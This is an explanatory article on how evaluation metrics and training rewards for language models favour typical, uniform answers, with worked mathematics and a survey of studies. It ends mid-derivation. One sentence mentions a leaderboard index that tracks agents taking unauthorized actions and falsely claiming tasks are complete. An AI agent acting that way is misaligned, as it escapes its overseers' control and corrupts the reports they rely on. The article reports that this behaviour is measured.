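# How evaluation metrics for language models reward typical and uniform answers

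## How language models are scored, and what it means to favour the typical answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Two answers to the same question may therefore well differ. All the answers a model could give to a prompt, each with its probability, make up its output distribution, and any answer a user sees is one draw from it. When a setting called the temperature is 0, the program always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked.

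Companies, researchers and the public rank language models by their scores. Most of the well-known scores are per-response scores, which means that a grader marks each answer separately and the marks are averaged. Such an average does not measure how similar a model's answers to one prompt are. This matters because the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant often reduces variety, and developers guide that training with scores that leave variety out. It is therefore worth checking, for each score, whether a model gains by always giving its most typical answer.

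### One prompt, two models

The request "Write a metaphor about time" has many decent answers. Suppose model A compares time to a river in 98 of every 100 answers, while model B uses a river 30 times, a weaver 20 times, and a range of other images, such as thieves, tides and debt collectors, for the remaining 50. If readers rate every one of these metaphors 7 out of 10, both models average 7. Someone who asks once does equally well with either model, but someone who asks A for twenty ideas will get the river nearly every time. Similarly, if thirty pupils in a class each ask A once, nearly all of them will get the river.

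On this prompt, released models look more like A. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt to 25 models, collected 50 answers from each, and plotted the answers by similarity of meaning. Two clusters stood out, a large one around the river and a smaller one around the weaver. A two-dimensional plot hides finer differences, but two clusters is still few. The slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method for getting more varied output, include a starker case in which a model playing rock-paper-scissors chose rock 99 times in 100. Rock is a good move in a single round, but an opponent who has watched a few rounds can beat a player who almost always chooses it.

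This condition is usually called mode collapse. In statistics, the mode of a distribution is its most probable value, but a distribution with several separate peaks is also said to have several modes. Here the modes are the distinct kinds of answer (river, weaver, thief), and mode collapse is the loss of most of them from the output distribution. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes it similarly, as a model favouring a narrow set of responses when many others were plausible. A process is mode-seeking if it moves probability towards the most probable or highest-scoring answer and away from the rest. This causes collapse if it goes far enough, though a small shift may not. Setting the temperature to 0 also makes a model repeat itself, but a user can undo that by raising the temperature, whereas model A keeps giving river answers even at the ordinary setting.

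### The scores in use

A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to an opponent's. In the simplest design, the opponent is fixed. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, for example, each new model answers a set list of prompts, and a judge compares every answer with one that a reference model wrote earlier. This lets developers quickly gauge how a model handles open-ended questions without writing an answer key. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* places AlpacaEval among the standard tests of 2022–23, but the team behind the open model Olmo 3, which included Lambert, still ran a version of it in 2025.

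Arena, a public website that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, compares models with one another rather than with a fixed opponent. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site fits a Bradley–Terry rating, a single number for each model's strength, to all the pairwise results. People often call these ratings Elo scores, after the chess system they resemble. The text leaderboard for 22 November (Arena, 2026) listed 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, only 34 points ahead of the model in fifteenth place. Users consult the leaderboard to choose a chatbot, and laboratories also consult it, often before a model has a public name.

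When answers are clearly right or wrong, testers prefer pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Both suit mathematics, programming and exam questions, because an answer key or software tests can be used to check the answers. Published rankings tend to use pass@1. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines its results into an index of model ability, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* makes pass@1 the general rule. In version 5.0.1 of the index, current in November 2026, four of the nine component tests are labelled pass@1, and together they account for 45% of the total.

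That index shows how little room current practice leaves for variety. None of its nine tests gives credit for a range of different good answers. Several allow three or five attempts per task but average the results, which makes the score more stable but doesn't record whether the model varied its approach. Artificial Analysis also runs models without a reasoning stage at temperature 0, unless the developer recommends another value, which removes most of the variety from their answers. Reasoning models run at 0.6. AA-AnalystAgent, a test outside the index, uses pass^5, which gives a model credit for a task only if all five attempts succeed.

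Reports, presentations and stories have no answer key, so the grader is often a model judge, which is a language model instructed to grade or compare answers. Artificial Analysis uses such judges for AA-Briefcase, a simulation of long office projects that makes up 15% of the index. To assess the quality of analysis and presentation, a judge drawn from a panel of three models, each from a different company, compares two submissions for the same task. The mix of companies reduces the advantage a model might get from a judge of its own family. The comparison still doesn't measure how much a model's answers vary, because the judge never receives what the same model would have submitted on another attempt.

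A reward model does similar grading during training. Developers train it on records of which answers people or model judges preferred, and it then scores new answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. These scores may affect what users read more than any leaderboard does, though few users ever see the scores.

### Why a score reaches beyond the league table

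Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are two versions of one tool. Both score the quality of generated text, but developers use reward models to change a language model and metrics to monitor it. Before reward models existed, researchers trained translation and summarization systems directly on BLEU and ROUGE, metrics that count words shared with a reference text. The resulting systems scored well but wrote clumsy prose. A later metric, BLEURT, appeared in 2020 and went through a public comparison of metrics, and by 2021 researchers were testing it as a training reward. Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law here, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Despite this overlap, fewer than 10% of the citations Gehrmann analysed crossed between research on reward models and research on metrics.

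A score can shape models even when they are not trained on it directly, because developers use it to make decisions. According to Lambert, developers use benchmark results to choose the mix of training data, the training settings and which saved version of a model to release, and laboratories work to raise their results on about fifty priority tests. Arena lets companies enter unreleased models under codenames, so they can test many variants and see which one voters prefer. In a 2025 post, the site, then called LMArena, told its voters that their preferences had already changed how companies train models and which models they release, and that it shares some of the data with the companies. Arena sells evaluations and so has reason to overstate its influence, but Lambert, who has built models, describes the role of scores in general in much the same way.

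When developers choose between models by score, even a small bias toward typical answers matters. If two candidates differ only in how varied their answers are, and the less varied one scores slightly higher, developers release that one and build the next year's candidates from it. An unbiased score wouldn't favour the less varied model, but it also wouldn't correct for a loss of variety caused by something else in training.

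### Three verdicts on a score

The test for tilt is a comparison. Take a model whose answers vary, and set beside it a collapsed copy that always gives the original's most typical answer. Then one of three verdicts applies:

- The score *strictly favours collapse* if the copy does better.
- The score is *indifferent* to collapse if the two do equally well.
- The score *penalises collapse* if the copy does worse.

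In the metaphor example above, every answer earns 7, so Model B and its collapsed copy get the same average rating. If readers like the river metaphor slightly more and give it 7.5, Model B averages 7.15 and its collapsed copy averages 7.5, so the score now favours collapse. Zhang and colleagues call this preference typicality bias, meaning that readers favour familiar, predictable text over equally good but less usual text. They describe it as a tiebreaker, which is why it does the most damage on prompts with many good answers. A coverage measure, which credits the range of acceptable answers in a set, penalises collapse. For example, if it counts distinct metaphors in ten draws, the collapsed copy gets 1.

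Whether a score favours the typical answer therefore depends on its graders and questions as well as the score itself. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 40%. A collapsed copy that always gives the model's most common answer is right every time, so pass@1 rewards the collapse. If the model is instead right only 40% of the time, the copy is always wrong. The original would still find the right answer within ten attempts in more than 99% of cases, so pass@10 penalises the collapse heavily. In practice, Lambert notes, raising the temperature can hurt pass@1 and help pass@100.

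A metric's indifference can hide a failure, though it may often be harmless. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, defines a measurement as blind to a failure if it returns a healthy-looking value while the system is failing and no other signal reveals the problem. One of the examples comes from Pandey (2026), *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, which lists "distribution collapse" among seven ways that AI agents fail in commercial use. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive evaluation periods while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. This is a single case, and the two sources are hardly independent, since Pandey also labelled data for Bajaj's study. Still, it shows that a team watching only accuracy could have missed the change entirely.

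### Repetition, likeness and neglected preferences

Complaints about "homogenization" tend to combine several problems. One is repetition within a model, which gives the same answer each time it is asked. Another is similarity across models, where different models give the same answer. Jiang and colleagues separate these two, and warn that pooling several models may add little variety if all of them learned from similar data. Either problem can occur alone. If one model always uses a river metaphor and another always uses a thief metaphor, each is repetitive but they differ from each other. If both use the same wide range of metaphors, they are similar without being repetitive. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, suggest that reducing repetition within models may also reduce similarity across them. This is plausible, but models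 could become more varied and still share the same range of answers.

The neglect of minority preferences is a separate problem. Suppose 70% of users like short answers and 30% like long ones. A model that is always brief wins 70% of votes against one that is always thorough, so it ranks higher. If the model instead gave long answers at random 30% of the time, the users who like them would still get the wrong length most of the time. They need a model that adapts to the person. A single average also hides the fact that these users exist. Jiang and colleagues criticise current judges and reward models for assuming one consensus notion of quality on questions where people reasonably disagree.

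### When sameness is what people want

Whether variety is good depends on the task. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts tasks into four contexts according to what people want from the answer. In the epistemic context they want facts or sound reasoning, and a model that varies its answer to "What is the capital of France?" will sometimes be wrong. In the safety context they want consistent behaviour, such as refusing to help build a weapon however the request is phrased, or giving every customer the same account of company policy. Arena's newest ranking belongs in the safety context because it covers behaviour that people want agents to avoid every time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site introduced an Alignment Index in October that tracks unauthorized actions and deceptive claims of completion in real agent sessions.

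Dhingra's interactional context covers brainstorming, fiction and open conversation, where a predictable answer is a failure. The societal context concerns representation. A model erases existing people and views if it gives the majority's background to every character whose background is unspecified, or settles every contested moral question according to one country's views. Sameness is a loss here too, but the remedy is a fair spread across groups, which novelty alone would not produce.

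Two almost identical prompts can differ in whether they have one right answer or many. Jain and colleagues, who distinguish eight types of task, put "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" in one type and "Name one Spanish-speaking country" in another. The second has about twenty right answers, but a model that says Mexico every time gets full marks for it under pass@1. A single task can also have one right answer but several ways to reach it, as with "How many divisors does 196 have?" *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that a narrower range of outputs helped with code, because models more often produced efficient programs, but was harmful when models declined to share diverse opinions.

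Dhingra's example is the question "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" The facts about drug interactions and dosage limits should not change from one answer to the next, but the range of treatments offered should be wide. A good answer can meet both requirements by listing medicines, therapy and other options side by side. Dhingra notes that current models tend to pack several views into one response like this, and vary less between responses as a result. A per-response score can reward this because the whole list is in the response being graded. Listing alternatives works for treatments but not for short stories, because a single story cannot contain several alternative plots.

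Developers mostly train one model for all these contexts, which makes them harder to reconcile because training for any single objective changes the model's answers everywhere. Dhingra points out that factual accuracy and safety both call for convergence and that standard training pursues them together, which puts fiction and fair representation at a systematic disadvantage. Dhingra draws on other researchers' experiments, adds no new measurements, and offers no rule for settling the conflicts.

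## What the mathematics says about each score

One formula covers most of the scores in common use. Take a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let m(y) be the average mark that answer y earns from the graders. The model's expected score is then

S(p) = Σ p(y) × m(y),

summed over every possible answer. Note that m(y) does not depend on p. An answer earns the same mark whether the model gives it once in a thousand requests or every single time, and the next few paragraphs follow from that alone.

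### Why no mixture beats the best single answer

If a website sends a share λ of its requests to model 1 and the rest to model 2, a visitor gets answer y with probability λp₁(y) + (1 − λ)p₂(y). Substituting this into the formula gives the site a score of λS(p₁) + (1 − λ)S(p₂), the weighted average of the two models' scores. A score with this property is linear in the output distribution.

The same reasoning applies to a single model. Model B from the metaphor example behaves like a website that sends 30% of its requests to a river-only model, 20% to a weaver-only model, and so on. A model that always gives answer y scores m(y), so Model B scores a weighted average of the marks, which can't exceed the largest of them. If M is the highest mark available, no model scores above M, and a model that always gives one answer marked M scores exactly M. The same is true of a test with many prompts,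 because the model can give a different fixed answer to each. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves the same two facts, linearity and a one-answer optimum, for the choice of a single next token.

This shows that collapse onto the *top-scoring* answer is optimal, but that answer need not be the model's most typical one. A collapsed copy that always gives the original's most probable answer improves on the original only if that answer scores above the original's average. The model in the last section was right 40% of the time and gave the same wrong answer the other 60%, so collapsing onto its most probable answer cut its score from 40% to zero.

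### What happens when answers tie

A model reaches the maximum M exactly when every answer it gives earns M. If only one answer earns M, the optimal model always gives that answer. If a hundred answers earn M, a model that always repeats one of them scores the same as a model that gives all hundred equally often. Under per-response scoring, variety among equally good answers therefore has no effect on a model's score, but including any answer even slightly worse than the best lowers it.

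Some published claims go further than the mathematics supports. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) includes a proposition that, for mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct solution. But the objective is the total probability of correct solutions, which is 1 for any mixture of them. Bajaj makes the opposite error in writing that no per-output quality metric can reveal mode collapse. When a model drops answers, its average quality score changes unless those answers were, on average, as good as the one it kept.

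Small changes to the reward can also break ties. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) analyses what happens when a developer adds a small bonus for correct formatting, or a small penalty for length, to a reward that many answers share. However small the adjustment, only the answers it favours remain optimal. Typicality bias would have the same effect, even if readers preferred the river metaphor by only a hundredth of a point. Training may break a tie even without an adjustment. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives that the more probable of two equally good answers gains probability faster, though by the paper's equation this happens only while the model still gives some worse answers.

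### Sixty per cent want A

Suppose 60% of the people who send a certain prompt want answer A and 40% want answer B, and the model can't tell which person is asking. Let a be the probability that it answers A. The share of people who get what they want is

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a.

If 60% of people want answer A and 40% want answer B, a model that answers A with probability a satisfies 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) of them, which rises linearly with a. A model that always answers A satisfies 60%. A model that samples in proportion to demand, with a = 0.6, satisfies 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%, eight points less, although it reproduces the distribution of what people want more faithfully.

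In general, if a share w(y) of people want answer y and the model gives each answer with probability w(y), the average share of people it satisfies is the sum of w(y)² over all answers. Its collapsed copy, which always gives the most popular answer, satisfies a share equal to the largest w(y). The sum can't exceed that share, and equals it only if all the answers that anyone wants are equally popular. So whenever demand is uneven, any score that counts satisfied users one answer at a time ranks the faithful sampler below its collapsed copy.

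Pass@1 fits the same arithmetic when the model is unsure. Suppose that on each of many exam questions, the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. The average mark is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the line is the same as before. A model that always answers A gets 60% of the questions right, while one that reflects its uncertainty by answering B 40% of the time gets 52%. Always choosing A is sensible for factual questions with a single attempt, and few people would want a doctor to pick the less likely diagnosis four times in ten. The same score becomes a problem when developers use it on prompts where the 40% are people with a different need.

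### Win rates and rewards

Measuring a win rate against a fixed opponent changes only the marks. The mark for answer y becomes the share of comparisons that y would win against the opponent's outputs. In the running example, suppose the opponent is the proportional sampler and a tie counts as half a win. A model that always answers A ties 60% of the time, when the opponent also answers A. The other 40% of the time the opponent answers B, and 60% of voters choose A. The model's win rate against the proportional sampler is therefore (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.30 + 0.24 = 54%.

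With the opponents' ratings held fixed, a Bradley–Terry rating rises with the win rate, so the strategy that wins the most votes also gets the highest rating. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a 54 to 46 vote split is a gap of about 28 points. A real leaderboard mixes many kinds of prompt, and most of them would not contribute a gap like this one.

Average reward is linear for the same reason. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes would rate A above B by the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41, so the average reward rises steadily with a. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which prevents full collapse, but that penalty is not part of the score.

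Generative perplexity is defined so that the most typical answer gets the best score. Researchers often report it for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of adding a token at a time. The model writes text, and a second, frozen language model computes how predictable that text is; lower is better. Franca and Tong (2026) prove in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that the best possible generator under this metric always produces the single passage to which the frozen model assigns the highest probability. This generator scores better than samples from the frozen model itself. They also built a generator that needs no training and cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a web corpus in order of frequency, so it produces the same gibberish every time. It scored 19.6, compared with 20.7 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, and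 17.1 for real web text.

Franca and Tong contrast this with validation perplexity, which is based on the probability that the model under test assigns to text written by people. Reversing the roles removes the linearity. In the running example, a model that always answers A has infinite perplexity, because it gives B zero probability and 40% of people write B. The 60/40 model gets the lowest possible perplexity, 1.96. Validation perplexity is a proper scoring rule, which means that the average score is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

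### Two draws instead of one

Now let each person see two independent draws and be satisfied if either is the answer they want. Someone who wants A misses out only if both draws are B, which has probability (1 − a)². Someone who wants B misses out with probability a². The satisfied share is

1 − 0.6(1 − a)² − 0.4a².

Always answering A still satisfies 60%, because the second draw repeats the first. The satisfied share is highest where its derivative, 1.2(1 − a) − 0.8a, is zero, which happens at a = 0.6. The share is then 1 − 0.096 − 0.144 = 76%, which is 16 percentage points more than always answering A, whereas with one draw the same sampler satisfied eight points fewer.

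For k draws the exponents become k, and the derivative is zero when

a / (1 − a) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/(k − 1)).

As k grows, the exponent on the right shrinks towards 0 and the best mixture approaches half and half. With many draws, the popular answer is nearly certain to appear anyway, so it is best to put any spare probability on the less popular one.

| Draws (k) | Best chance of A | Satisfied at the best mixture | Satisfied when sampling 60/40 | Satisfied by always A |
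|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| 3 | 55.1% | 87.9% | 87.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 51.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 60% |

Proportional sampling is exactly right at k = 2 when there are only two answers, but not generally when there are more. If 50%, 30% and 20% of people want three different answers, the best mixture for two draws is about 61%, 35% and 3%, which nearly eliminates the least popular answer. A small k still favours the majority, so anyone who wants a fair spread across groups can't rely on it.

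Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, derive the general version for exam questions. If answer i is right with probability pᵢ and the model gives it with probability qᵢ, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^N. They prove an upper limit on the probability an optimal model gives its most probable answer, and the limit falls as N rises. With two attempts and two answers that have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, the limit is 60%, which matches the calculation above.

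Their analysis also shows that pass@1 and pass@N can't rank two models differently on a single question with a known right answer. If a model gives that answer with probability s, its chance of success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^N, which rises whenever s rises. The rankings can differ only when there are several questions or doubt about the answer. Chen and colleagues give an example with two questions. One model always gets the first question right and the second wrong, so it scores 50% however often it tries. The other has a 10% chance of getting each question right on each attempt. It scores 10% on one attempt, overtakes the first model at seven, and approaches 100% as attempts increase.

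### At least one success, or all of them

Some users need an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to succeed every time. Testers therefore also report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability s,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k, and pass^k = s^k.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate. Its pass^3 is about 42%, while the first formula gives a pass@3 of 98%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers expect to be reliable.

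Pass@2 and pass^2 add up to twice pass@1, because the chance of at least one success plus the chance of two is 1 − (1 − s)² + s² = 2s. If two models have the same pass@1, the one with the higher pass@2 therefore has a pass^2 that is lower by the same amount. In the running example, sampling 60/40 has a pass@2 of 76% and a pass^2 of 28%, which sum to twice its pass@1 of 52%.

The conflict grows with k. Compare a model that succeeds half the time on every task with one that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At ten attempts, the first model has a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%, while the second has 50% on both. In the 60/40 case, pass^k equals 0.6a^k + 0.4(1 − a)^k, which stays at 60% for a model that always answers A and falls towards zero for any mixture as k grows. Pass^k also penalises mixing when A and B are equally likely to be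 right, although pass@1 is then the same for every mixture.

Testers estimate both quantities from a limited number of recorded runs. Suppose a model succeeds in c of n attempts, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) sets the standard estimators side by side:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

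The first formula gives the share of groups of k recorded attempts that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. With c = 6 successes in n = 10 attempts and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs. Six pairs contain two failures, so the other 39 contain at least one success, and the first estimate is 87%. Fifteen pairs contain two successes, so the second estimate is 33%. At k = 1, both formulas reduce to the plain success rate, c/n.

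The estimates have limits as evidence of variety. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, points out that they predict the results of new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays the same. A high pass@k describes the model's current output distribution, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model could do after more training. The same paper adds that zero observed successes do not prove a true success rate of zero.

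Current models rank differently on pass@k and pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on 507 business tasks that each model tried 20 times. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, 93.89%, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20. In one setting of *Bank-World*, a Gemini model solved 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight tries, and an Opus model solved 17. However, Opus solved six tasks on all eight tries, while Gemini solved none on all eight. These scores measure only success and failure, not whether the successful attempts resembled one another.

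Pass@k also rewards variety only when it raises the chance that at least one of the k answers is correct. If the task is to name a Spanish-speaking country, a model that always answers Mexico and a model that names ten different Spanish-speaking countries both have a pass@10 of 100%.

### Majority voting

In majority voting, a developer draws many samples and submits the most common answer. With enough samples, this is almost always the model's most probable answer, so voting has the same effect as collapsing the model, but after sampling. With three samples from the 60/40 sampler, the vote produces A 64.8% of the time and satisfies 53% of people. With 101 samples, it satisfies nearly 60%, which the collapsed copy reaches with one.

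Whether voting helps depends on whether the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads the rest over six wrong answers at 10% each, voting makes it right almost always, given enough samples. If the other 60% all goes to one wrong answer, a vote of three lowers accuracy from 40% to 35%, and more votes lower it towards zero, even though the right answer still appears among the samples. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measures this loss as the difference between pass@K and the accuracy of the rule that picks the final answer.

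Alternatively, a reward model can choose among the samples. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) combines this method with voting by using the reward model to score only the answers that the language model gives often enough, because a reward model is trained on few examples of rare answers and is more likely to score them wrongly. This may well improve accuracy, but the reward model never scores a good answer that is too unusual. Using the vote itself as a training reward is riskier. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives a model to its own most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

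### Is win rate the only evaluation that pairwise data can support?

The common scores discussed so far happen to be linear. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that preference data require linearity. Each record in such data consists of a prompt, one answer from each of two competitors, and a label for the answer the rater preferred. Zhang and Ranganath impose two conditions to determine which ways of turning a model into a single number are consistent with these data.

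The first, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt, the model always gives one answer and the opponent always gives another. The evaluation must then be an increasing function, h, of the probability that raters prefer the model's answer, so a model can't score higher by giving an answer that raters are less likely to prefer.

They call the second condition prevalence-consistency. If a model is a mixture of two others, with weights a and b that sum to 1, its evaluation φ must satisfy

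φ(a p₁ + b p₂) = a φ(p₁) + b φ(p₂),

and the same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents. The theorem states that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it is a win rate, averaged over prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers, with h applied to each preference probability. The proof is short. Preference-consistency fixes the value for single answers, every discrete distribution is a mixture of single answers, and prevalence-consistency fixes the value of every mixture.

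Prevalence-consistency, applied to the model, is the same condition as the linearity described at the start of this section. Zhang and Ranganath assume it, so their theorem isn't independent evidence that a good evaluation should be indifferent to variety. If the opponent is fixed, every evaluation the theorem permits lets a model get the best possible score by repeating a single answer.

There are still good reasons for the assumption. If each visitor to the website that sends half its requests to each of two models asks only once, the site's value is the average of the values the two groups receive. A visitor who got a poor answer gains nothing from a stranger getting a different one. An evaluation that departed from the average would have to give some answers more weight than their share of what users see, and the data give no reason to do so. The condition also helps identify weak substitutes.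 Developers sometimes check how accurately a model ranks stored pairs of answers, but the model might hardly ever write either of them. Average reward meets the condition if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, since it is then a win rate with a particular h. Under that formula, every choice of h has the same set of optimal models. That set includes all mixtures of the top-rated answers, so ties are harmless here too.

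But the visitor may ask more than once. Suppose people compare the pair {A, A} with the pair {A, B}. The 60% who want A have no reason to prefer either pair, and the 40% who want B choose {A, B}. If ties count as half, the varied pair wins 70% of the comparisons. Votes between single answers can't establish this, however many there are, because a 60/40 split is equally consistent with 40% of people needing B and with everyone slightly preferring A and having no use for B. Adding B is worth a great deal in the first case and nothing in the second, so evaluators have to collect preferences between sets separately.

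The theorem still holds against this reply if we treat the whole set of answers as one answer, because win rate is linear in the probabilities of sets. The best policy is then to give one top-scoring set every time, but that set may contain both A and B. Win rate is no longer linear in the model's single-answer probabilities, as the formula for two draws shows. Whether the theorem's original assumption is reasonable therefore depends on how people use a model. It is hard to fault for isolated questions, but for brainstorming, a class of thirty pupils, or anyone who asks for another answer, it leaves out what matters, which is how good the answers are as a set.

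Recommendation systems faced this problem earlier. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) models a viewer who wants a romance 70% of the time and an action film otherwise. If the value of a list is the sum of its films' expected values, then by linearity the best list has only romances. If the viewer watches only the best film on the list, each extra romance adds less, and a twentieth adds almost nothing. Under one assumption about how film quality varies, the best long list is then 70% romance and 30% action. It leans further towards romance when exceptional films are common enough, and approaches an even split when quality takes only a few possible values. Peng and colleagues also choose the list as a whole, which is more efficient than drawing at random. In the 60/40 example, choosing one A and one B satisfies everyone, while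 two independent draws satisfy 76%.

A score for a set of answers can reward variety without rewarding nonsense. The score in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives incorrect answers no value and is higher when correct answers overlap less in meaning. With its scale setting at 1, eight completely dissimilar correct answers score 5.5 and eight identical ones score 2.2.

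### The exception: cycles and an opponent that adapts

When people compare single answers, a mixture is optimal in one case, which requires three answers and a circular pattern of preference. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

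Against a fixed opponent, the score is still linear in the model's probabilities. If the opponent always answers A, the best reply is C every time, which wins two thirds of comparisons. If the opponent instead chooses after studying the model, a model that repeats a single answer wins only one third, because the opponent picks the answer that beats it. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons whatever the opponent does. The score here is the lowest win rate over all possible opponents. Each of those win rates is linear, but the lowest of them can be highest when the model mixes its answers.

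Nash learning from human feedback is a training method built on this game, in which two models each try to produce the answer that raters prefer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method's solution is a mixture of answers if and only if no answer beats every other by majority, and that, barring ties, the mixture then contains at least three answers. A reward model can't represent such a cycle of preferences, because the answer with the highest reward would have to beat the rest. Reward-based training is therefore prone to collapse on one answer even when a cycle exists, if it is fully optimised and has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

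It is less clear how often this matters. Liu and colleagues show that if raters rank answers at random according to a standard model, an overall winner becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three raters, the probability of a winner shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers. But real raters often agree, and when one answer is plainly best, the solution is no longer a mixture. The method also doesn't help the minority in the 60/40 prompt, because A beats B by majority and the solution is always to answer A. Liu and colleagues describe the result as preserving minority preferences, but this is accurate only for minorities whose preferences form part of a cycle.

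*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) considers versions of the game that first transform each preference share t by a function Ψ. To guarantee a mixture whenever there is no overall winner, Ψ must satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t. The untransformed share satisfies this with equality, and a logarithm fails it. Win rates against a fixed reference model and ratings from past votes are not games of this type, because the opponents' answers don't respond to the model's strategy.

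The table below applies each metric to the 60/40 prompt, counting a tie in a comparison as half a win.

| Metric | Always A | Sampling 60/40 | Verdict on collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark or reward (1 if wanted, 0 if not) | 60% | 52% | Strictly favours collapse onto the top-scoring answer; indifferent among ties |
| pass@1 | 60% | 52% | Strictly favours collapse onto the answer most likely to be right; indifferent among correct answers |
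| Win rate against the 60/40 sampler | 54% | 50% | Strictly favours collapse onto the answer that wins most; indifferent among ties |
| Bradley–Terry rating | 28 points higher | baseline | Same as win rate against the same opponents |
| pass^2 | 60% | 28% | Strictly favours collapse under doubt, more strongly as k grows; indifferent among correct answers |
| Majority vote of three | 60% | 53% | Favours collapse if the most probable answer is the best; indifferent with very many samples |
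| Generative perplexity | depends on the scoring model | depends on the scoring model | Strictly favours collapse onto the scoring model's most probable text |
| Lowest win rate against an adapting opponent | 50% | 46% | Favours collapse if one answer beats all others; penalises it if none does |
| pass@2 | 60% | 76% | Penalises collapse when the model is unsure or users differ; indifferent among correct answers |
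| Best answer in a list of two | 60% | 76%, or 100% with one of each | Penalises collapse when users differ |
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | infinite | 1.96 | Penalises collapse |

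## Experiments that train models towards these scores

In experiments, models trained towards the scores in the table above usually lose much of the variety among their correct answers. Most of these scores rate equally good answers the same, so in principle training towards them need not reduce that variety at all. The loss comes partly from how training reaches a high score, which the score's formula doesn't describe.

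Many of the experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples several answers to a prompt, a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more probable. The average reward is the model's pass@1 on the training prompts, so RLVR directly trains the model towards the usual score for mathematics and code. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer's reward with the average for all the answers sampled for that prompt, then raises the probability of answers above the average and lowers the probability of those below it.

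### The optimum with a penalty for drift

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the probability after training, R(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

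π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(y) gives β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substituting that into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y)).

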